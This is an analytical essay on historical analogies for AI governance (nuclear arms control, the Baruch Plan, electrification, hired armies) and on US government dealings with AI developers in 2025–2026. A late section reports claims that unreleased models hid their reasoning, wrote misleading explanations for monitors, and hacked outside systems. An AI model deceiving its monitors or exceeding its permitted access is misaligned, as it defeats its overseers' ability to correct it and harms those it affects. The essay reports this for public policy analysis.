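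The closest test of a popular AI comparison is a survey published in January 2019 by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. Americans in the survey read one of three short news articles about an AI arms race with China, or none. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that two of the articles had little effect. The third warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and it cut agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The warning alone can't explain this result, because one of the other two articles also gave it. That article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity, whereas the effective one quoted Elon Musk.

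Everyone in that survey, including those who read no article, was first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to different messages about a race, but not how calling the competition a race affects their views. Testing that would require a comparison group that read about the same Chinese and American investments without the word "race".

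## What reviews and critics say about analogies for AI

Academics who compare AI with something from the past usually publish their reasons, so others can check the comparison. They have done this most thoroughly for nuclear weapons. Hatz found the 43 works in the review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for publications in English, then following up their references.

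Hatz's review included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria are sensible for collecting lessons, but they bias the sample by excluding any work that judged the comparison useless and recommended nothing. Hatz concludes that the comparison is valuable even though AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. The review is good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it has improved policy.

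### What researchers take from the nuclear age

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. The works on early years cover the 1940s, when physicists could foresee the bomb but nobody had built one. Those on domestic safety cover nuclear power stations, whose operators may have to show in advance that a risk stays below a set limit and insure against accidents. Hatz finds the domestic group quite optimistic, which makes sense because a regulated company running a reactor is fairly similar to one running an AI model.

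Analogies are harder to draw in works on rivalry and agreements. Sastry and colleagues propose controlling advanced computer chips much as governments control uranium, since both are physical and chips come from few suppliers. They admit that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that sharing complex devices requires a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets while helping the other.

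Researchers reviewed by Hatz name many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would struggle to see what a rival is doing with it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, add one that deserves more attention. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. Nobody can yet see a similar point at which more AI would stop being useful. Without such a point, governments would have more to lose by agreeing to limit AI than by agreeing to limit nuclear weapons.

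Hatz mainly argues that these differences matter less than critics think, because most authors are not trying to copy nuclear policy. They use the nuclear past for vocabulary, as a warning, and as a reason to consider bolder options.

The vocabulary of historical analogies can be useful. Under the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which neither side tries to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) for its own dominance because the other would sabotage the project. Comparing the two shows where the new idea is weaker, since everyone notices a missile attack, but a government would have to discover a rival's AI project in time to sabotage it.

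Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines a nuclear arms race with a race for a patent. In it, investing in safety can increase the danger, because competitors who feel safer deploy less mature systems sooner.

Hatz's review goes too far in arguing that a warning does not need the two cases to be closely alike, and that their differences may even be the reason for it. This is true of the warning that inspection methods designed for uranium won't work on software. But if someone warns that a treaty on AI will fail because a treaty on atomic energy failed, whatever caused the failure in the 1940s has to be present today, just as the causes of a past success would have to be present if they were recommending that we repeat it.

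Serious people once proposed a bolder option, giving an international body control of nuclear technology. No government ever set one up on those terms, so the nuclear case doesn't show that such a body can work.

### One failed plan and its many lessons

That proposal was the Baruch Plan. In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, recommended that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Within days the Soviet Union replied with a plan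 to get rid of the bombs first. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

People have been looking for lessons in this failure ever since. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* offered the failure as a guide to the next round of arms talks with the Soviet Union. Williams (2005) used it to think about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Writers on AI now use it too, but disagree about what it teaches.

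Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), writing for the RAND Corporation, attribute the plan's failure to unfairness. According to Hatz, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will never accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that agreements with dictatorships are hard even when excellent people negotiate in good faith, and that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. Signore Galilei admits to being unsure which lessons matter most.

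These diagnoses call for different treaties. If the problem was unfairness, negotiators should share the benefits of AI and avoid making anyone's advantage permanent. If it was sovereignty, even a fair treaty could fail, and it would be better to ask governments to give up less.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two powers mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of international control. If they are right, a fairer plan would probably have failed too, so the collapse of the talks is poor evidence for RAND's advice, though the advice may still be good. The American government's loss of hope also makes it hard to treat the episode as a test of good faith, as Signore Galilei does.

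Zaidi and Dafoe stress the more hopeful lesson that ideas which normally sound naive can become official policy. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they say that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics help this happen. But the same loss of hope counts against this lesson, because a government that backs a radical plan it expects to fail has not really accepted the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical".

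### Learning from a single case

All of these writers argue from one episode. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this and point out that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They address the problem by paying less attention to the outcome and more to the many decisions along the way: what officials believed, how they responded to new information, and why they changed their minds.

This gives them more to study, but the decisions were not independent. They concerned the same bomb and the same Soviet leader, and many of the same people made them, so together they are still close to a single case.

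Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, take the more obvious way out and use more cases. They asked whether the world should have one central body for AI or many smaller arrangements, and looked for recurring trade-offs in the history of trade, climate and environmental agreements. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. A central body for AI might therefore arrive too late. (The later trade talks also covered more subjects, so the number of parties isn't the only reason they dragged on.)

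On the other side, the World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on how well governments design the central body. This conclusion is less exciting than a call for an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it draws on a much wider range of experience.

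It is also impossible to test how a different plan would have fared in 1946. Ord, who studied the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, notes more generally that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise. The best substitute is a similar case with a different outcome, and nuclear history contains one.

In the early 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the tacit partnership that the United States and the Soviet Union formed in response. They began serious negotiations in 1965, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and, secretly, Israel had the bomb by 1973. A writer's conclusion about whether bitter rivals can agree to control a dangerous technology therefore depends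 on whether the writer starts from 1946, when they failed to agree, or from 1968, when they succeeded.

Critics could fairly say that such a flexible history proves nothing, so RAND explains what changed between the two episodes. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both stood to gain from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. Comparing the two episodes this way is much better than picking one, but other things had changed too. Stalin was dead, for example, and satellites had made it easier for each side to watch the other.

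The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by letting five countries keep theirs while the other members promised never to build any. Such an agreement can make the world safer from a technology while giving a few governments more control over it. Hatz notes that proposals to restrict AI to a club of advanced states invite the same complaint about concentrated power.

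The surviving record is also a problem. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written far less about the Soviet side. This does little harm to their lessons, which are largely about how American policy was made. It is a bigger problem for RAND's lesson, which depends on why Soviet leaders refused.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks that both supporters and critics of the nuclear comparison oversimplify. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she disputes the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people involved thought they couldn't stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. This weakens a popular objection to the comparison, that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments.

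Röhrlich also rejects the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Governments negotiated it and adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the safest. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA was partly a bid to shape the new world order. When the head of an AI company calls for a similar agency, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did before the US Senate in May 2023, it is reasonable to ask what the company would gain from helping to write the rules.

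### Choosing the comparison that suits you

Most of these writers agree that nuclear history is the right source of comparisons for AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, makes the more basic complaint that people arguing about AI can choose any comparison they like, and tend to choose one that makes their conclusion feel right.

One of Barnett's examples compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming and then tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison should be to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The example shows that good treatment doesn't guarantee a safe adult, but it gives no reason to think that AI systems will turn out like chimpanzees. Barnett would mostly replace such comparisons with detailed arguments about how AI systems work, or with a search for every relevant case, including counterexamples.

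Critics replied that Barnett had used analogies too. As an alternative picture, Barnett had described AIs as born into human society, shaped by people and living among them as helpers and friends. One reader pointed out that this sounds very much like children. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and labelled as such, which is fair. But the exchange suggests how hard it is to talk about a future technology without borrowing from something familiar. Detailed models of systems that don't exist yet also rest on assumptions that the modelers had to get from somewhere.

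A more moderate reply is that analogies are weak evidence rather than no evidence, and that models and well-chosen reference classes should override them. How weak they are depends on how the writer found them. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI has a 20% chance of being true. An advocate who is determined to find a vivid precedent could do so 95% of the time if the claim is true, and 90% of the time if it is false. After hearing the precedent, the reader should put the chance at

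(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.21

So the precedent has changed the reader's estimate by about one percentage point. Suppose instead that a researcher fixed a list of cases before looking at how they turned out, and that a match would appear 60% of the time if the claim is true but only 30% if it is false. A match would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same story can be much stronger evidence when it comes from a careful researcher than when it comes from a campaigner.

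This objection applies just as much to people who think AI is safe. Yann LeCun, who compared restrictions on AI to a ban on printing, has also compared AI to ballpoint pens. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, objects to the nuclear comparison. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors, partly because people can copy software without limit. Horowitz has said elsewhere that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon, but those comparisons need defending as much as the nuclear one does.

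Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, ties each precedent to a condition. If dangerous AI needs a lot of resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering are a better guide. If the risks are small, governments could treat it like the internet. The choice then depends on facts about AI rather than on which story is more gripping. Those facts may change, and a precedent that fits the most expensive models this year may not fit once cheaper ones catch up.

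In *Making sense of the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, RAND researcher Iskander Rehman argues that analogies should raise questions and open up possibilities, not supply probabilities. Rehman agrees with the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI may resemble a mixture of the printing press, the steam engine and the atomic bomb. This approach is useful for working out what to ask but less useful for making decisions, since a mixture of those three inventions is compatible with almost any forecast.

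### A catalogue of disasters

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which James Miller wrote with extensive help from AI and published in January 2026, collects far more cases than any of these works. Miller lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical or natural precedents for each. The precedents range from Cortés and the East India Company to cancer, slot machines and a fungus that controls ants. Miller aims to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns that already exist.

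One of the thirteen directly concerns who holds power. Miller warns that people may hire powerful AI systems the way rulers once hired soldiers, and that a ruler who gives hired soldiers control of his fortresses and treasury ends up worse off than if he had never hired them. There are ten examples.

| Hired force or contractor | What happened to the employer |
|---|---|
| Praetorian Guard, Rome | It murdered emperors and sold the throne, but the empire outlived it |
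| Janissaries, Ottoman Empire | They killed or obstructed reforming sultans until one destroyed them in 1826 |
| Mamluks, Egypt | They replaced the ruling dynasty |
| Wagner Group, Russia | The government survived a brief mutiny in 2023 |
| Mercenaries of Carthage | Carthage won a long war against them but lost Sardinia and Corsica |
| Saxons and others, Britain | They took over much of the country |
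| Catalan Company, Byzantine Empire | It ruined several provinces and then seized Athens |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan | They began a war for control of the country in 2023 |
| Polish troops in Haiti | Some changed sides, and France lost the colony |
| Microsoft, as IBM's supplier | IBM lost control of the personal computer market |

Hired forces can turn on their employers, and the Mamluks replaced theirs entirely. But most of the employers on the list survived. The Janissaries served the Ottomans for more than four centuries and helped them take Constantinople, so it is hard to believe that the sultans would have been better off without them. Miller is also wrong that Athens was Byzantine territory when the Catalans seized it in 1311. It belonged to a French duke who had hired them and then refused to pay, which makes the case a better example of a hired force turning on its employer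 than Miller realised.

The bigger problem is that the catalogue leaves out foreign forces known for their loyalty. The Byzantine emperors also hired the Varangian Guard, mostly Scandinavians and later Englishmen, who protected them for centuries. In 1527 most of the pope's Swiss Guard died so that he could escape from an invading army. Britain has recruited Gurkhas from Nepal since 1815. Without cases like these, nobody can tell from the catalogue whether betrayal is the usual result of hiring outsiders or a rare one. A reply in the essay's comments, apparently Miller's, agrees that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

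Comparing loyal and disloyal forces might also show why some rebel. Disputes over pay helped start the revolts in Carthage and Britain, and the Janissaries mutinied over pay too. AI systems don't earn wages, so someone who expects them to rebel needs to identify another cause, such as goals that their developers accidentally instilled during training.

The Polish troops are an odd example for a different reason. Napoleon sent them to put down an uprising of former slaves, and some refused once they understood what they were fighting for. Napoleon would have called this a failure of control, but people who fear that AI will give rulers perfectly obedient armies might see it as disobedience worth keeping.

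### Is AI a normal technology?

If picking cases one at a time is unreliable, an alternative is to decide what class of things AI belongs to and see how that class has behaved, but people disagree about the class. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because inventing a method is much quicker than getting people to build useful products with it and reorganise their work around them.

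Some critics compare AI to electricity. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and changing the layout of the whole building, which took new designs, new habits and a good deal of money.

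Narayanan and Kapoor also cite their own research on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They conclude that organisations are slow to adopt new AI where mistakes have serious consequences, and that institutions will therefore have time to adjust.

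*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, disputes this. It also rejects the views that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible and that people can safely control AI systems without first giving them the right goals. Recent experience mostly supports its position on the speed of adoption. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had about 800 million weekly users three years later. An office worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to rebuild the office. But letting AI run a hospital or an army, the kind of adoption that would let a ruler do without people, is a much bigger step than asking a chatbot for help.

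Electrification was slow because engineers and managers had to work out how to use electricity, and it couldn't help them think. If AI can redesign the factory, write the software and train the staff, it could speed up its own adoption. This difference is a stronger reason to doubt the electricity comparison than most of those on Hatz's list, because it affects the cause of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that much of the delay comes from laws, lawsuits, construction and distrust, which better thinking only partly removes, so the disagreement is about which obstacle takes longest to overcome.

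*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess as a parallel. After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, people working with computers could still beat computers playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to grandmasters with their own machines. Within about a decade, the programs had improved so much that a human partner added little. Someone who had studied only the years around 2005 would have expected people to keep a useful role indefinitely. Chess is a favourable case for machines, though, because its rules are fixed and losing a game carries no legal liability.

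Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, a normal technology can concentrate power. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's privately owned electricity industry, often through so many layers of subsidiaries that investors and state regulators struggled to tell who owned what. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up these structures. People who cite electricity as a reassuring precedent for AI should also consider this history.

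Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using the phrase "outside view." Psychologists use it to mean starting a forecast from how often something has happened in a class of similar cases, and research on forecasting has found that this tends to help. But people now apply the phrase to many other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that a prediction sounds too much like science fiction. The research doesn't show that all of these work. Some readers replied that most of them are still forms of statistical reasoning. Another predicted that if people gave up the phrase, they would say "reference class" instead and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted.

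Some evidence now supports Kokotajlo's side of the argument. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on ordinary political and economic questions, have underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. This suggests that the habits that serve them well elsewhere were too conservative here. But their errors about test performance don't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

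One proposed rule is that a reference class is good to the extent that people on both sides accept it. Insurers have good classes for house fires. There is nothing comparable for AI, so a forecaster has to spread the odds over several classes. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI belongs with technologies like electricity, where the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and gives a 10% chance that it belongs with the arrival of a more capable competitor, where the chance is 50%. The overall risk is

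0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

or about 5%. If the figure for ordinary technologies were ten times higher, the total would rise only to 5.9%. If the chance that AI belongs in the other class were 20% instead of 10%, the total would double. With these invented numbers, years of careful research on electricity would hardly change the forecast, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that AI isn't like electricity.

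The record of past technologies is also less reassuring than it seems. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* drew its reassuring conclusion from only four technologies. By the same reasoning that set an upper limit on the risk of coups in rich democracies, four successes in a row are compatible with a risk of failure as high as 53% each time. The economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues list 24 technologies that transformed whole economies. Even if all 24 had turned out well, the risk for the next one could still be as high as about 12%. The list also could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because no one would have survived to compile it.

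People who argue that AI is safe therefore need more historical evidence than people who argue only that it could be dangerous. A single example can't show that AI is safe, so they need a long record of cases that really are alike. Anyone who argues that a disaster is likely, rather than merely possible, needs that record too.

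## What governments and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some predictions drawn from history can now be compared with events. Schubert wrote in 2023 that the US government would step in if it came to see AI as a security threat. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that a developer would keep its most capable systems secret for months. Hadshar worried that one group might pull far ahead of everyone else. All three wrote before the main events of 2026, so they couldn't have fitted their predictions to those events.

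### When the US government stepped in

For most of 2025 the Trump administration promised to leave AI companies alone. In May it announced that it would rescind Biden-era limits on exporting AI technology, which it said would have stifled American innovation. But it had already intervened in the chip trade in April, when it told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, to get a licence before selling its H20 chip to China. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

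The US government's first public dispute with a frontier AI developer was over a military contract. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry, or to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would restrict military contractors from using its products. In late February they declared it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

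That same month Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding, with the help of classified tests, which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in this scheme authorised compulsory licensing.

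Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that this covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards, and access returned the next day.

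On 26 June, while the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning to give everyone access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

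These events fit Schubert's view that governments put security ahead of ideology in an emergency. The Trump administration was unusually hostile to AI regulation, yet it took two leading models off the market about two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Altman's comment is also testimony that a company changed its plans because of the government, which Schubert's essay lacked, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner infers fear from the timing, since OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

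A less dramatic reading is that officials used a well-known law and soon relented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the likely authority was a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. The department had sent such letters to chip companies fairly regularly. It lifted the Anthropic directive after 18 days.

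But latent power often takes the form of a known law that officials rarely use, so the statute's existence counts only against the claim that the power was secret. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, and the public learned of the order from Anthropic. The same Just Security analysis calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national rather than particular buyers.

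The quick reversal is harder to interpret. The government got what it wanted in under three weeks if Anthropic's new safeguards were substantial, but it backed down if they were a token gesture. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials, so the reversal alone does not show whether the government's position was strong or weak.

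The government may also have had little of this power before the crisis. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts. PYMNTS repeats his description of the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. If he is right, officials could stop a release but were poorly equipped to judge whether they should. The expertise may have been elsewhere in the government, since the NSA has a large technical staff. That would support a version of Schubert's view in which the parts of a strong state already exist but nobody has put them together yet.

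Courts also limit this power. According to a second Just Security analysis, the president could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing by executive order without authority from Congress, and judges would quickly have blocked an attempt. This may be why the administration relied on requests and a letter to one company. These avoid a court case as long as companies comply, and most will if a legal fight would take longer than the delay.

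The events of June showed that the government could stop a release, but there is less evidence that it could make a developer do something. The Pentagon had tried and failed to get new terms from Anthropic, and it did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It instead signed a contract with OpenAI, which said the contract's terms respected much the same two limits. The June order barred some of Anthropic's own staff from using the company's best models. This could have done great damage to Anthropic's research if the order had lasted, but it would not have let the government direct that research.

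Some observers suspected that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic because it disliked the company. The administration's request to OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 counts against that explanation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the GPT-5.6 case as the answer to whether officials had singled Anthropic out. But officials treated the two companies differently, since Anthropic received a legal order and lost models that were already on sale, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch. Either a general security policy or hostility toward Anthropic could explain that difference.

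#### Licensing by another name

Writers with different politics concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. A contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said so when Trump signed the June order, before the Commerce Department acted, and deserves more credit than the many commentators who said it afterwards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the system as arbitrary and applied after the fact, but noted that Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases. The dispute is therefore less about whether the state should have this power than about who can see and challenge how it is used.

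Conner's argument bears most directly on the concentration of power. He points out that if the rules are secret, a president could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help another. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covered and who had seen it.

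In public, the administration kept stressing self-regulation. On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact under which companies police themselves, with help from outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

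Two months later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, though he could not fully explain why it kept this quiet. If that is accurate, anyone who judged the government by the accord made the mistake that Schubert calls naive behaviourism. The best evidence of concealment in these two years may then concern the government rather than the companies. That evidence is thin, however, because VandeHei names no sources for it, and the government had already announced in the June order that the NSA would run classified tests. Officials seem to have hidden only how often they rejected models or pulled them back.

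### What developers kept to themselves

In November the reporter Madison Mills (2026) published the most detailed account of AI companies' unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any on sale, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to release future models at all, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

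Neither company denied the account in the replies she printed. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

This supports Kokotajlo's prediction that the best systems would stay inside the company for a time. It is weaker evidence that the companies are hiding their capabilities so that people underestimate them, because both have advertised what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI used another to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Companies also ordinarily hold a model back while engineers test it.

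The companies publicized their problems less than their models' abilities. Basu mentions a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, outsiders had a fairly good idea of how capable the models were but a worse idea of how well anyone could control them. Knowing how well the models can be controlled is more useful to a government or a voter.

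Madison Mills's two dozen sources are not a random sample of the thousands of people at each company, because frightened employees have more reason to call a reporter than those who think the work is going well. The sources also knew about the same debates, so they provide less evidence than two dozen independent witnesses would. But the main point is hard to dismiss, because neither company denied in its reply that its internal models were stronger than its public ones.

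#### The weaknesses in encryption

The cryptography findings are a better test of the prediction, because the companies admit they are withholding something. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. These private conversations had been going on since the summer, and the secret held for months.

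On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer codes meant to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated with it.

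On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The episode resembles what Kokotajlo described. If the discoveries date from the summer, the companies probably announced them three to six months later, within the range he guessed, and senior officials knew before the public did. But he was writing about AGI and a company that feared being shut down, while a mathematical weakness in a code is a much narrower secret, and the motive for keeping it is more respectable.

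Security researchers usually report a flaw first to the people who can fix it, and the two companies say they were giving defenders time. IBM had a similar reason for keeping quiet in the 1970s about its attack on other ciphers, although its silence also preserved an American advantage. The two companies could have had both motives, and their joint statement can't show which mattered more.

The companies' later behaviour might show whether their motive is defensive. Both plan to move their own systems to the newer codes by the middle of 2027. The defensive motive will look more convincing if they then publish what they found, or explain who would still be put at risk by publication, and less convincing if they say nothing for years while selling code-breaking services to one government. This test is imperfect because hospitals, banks and small companies may still be using the old codes in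 2027, which would be a good reason to delay publication.

It is still uncertain what the NSA asked for. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause. VandeHei had written that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a request, but it endorses a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Including that argument is weak evidence that someone had suggested slowing down, since the newspapers had raised the idea two days earlier.

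#### How outsiders found out

The table lists the main disclosures of 2026 by how they reached the public. The official's confirmation in the first row comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

| What outsiders learned | Date | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| The order against Mythos and Fable | 12 June | Anthropic announced it, and a US official confirmed the letter |
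| The limits on GPT-5.6 | 25 June | The Information reported them, and OpenAI confirmed them the next day |
| Warnings that OpenAI executives had brushed aside | 29 September | The New York Times reported them |
| Internal models far stronger than public ones | 24 November | More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | 2–5 December | The NSA issued a warning, and the companies then confirmed the findings |
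| The reported request for a pause | 3 December | Unnamed people spoke to The New York Times |
| The NSA's slowing of unreleased models | 6 December | Axios reported it without naming a source |

Anthropic could hardly have hidden the 12 June order, because its customers lost access that night. Most of the less visible facts came from reporters and unnamed sources. The public did not first learn of any of these cases from a report required by an AI safety law.

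Two state laws are supposed to make such reports routine. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

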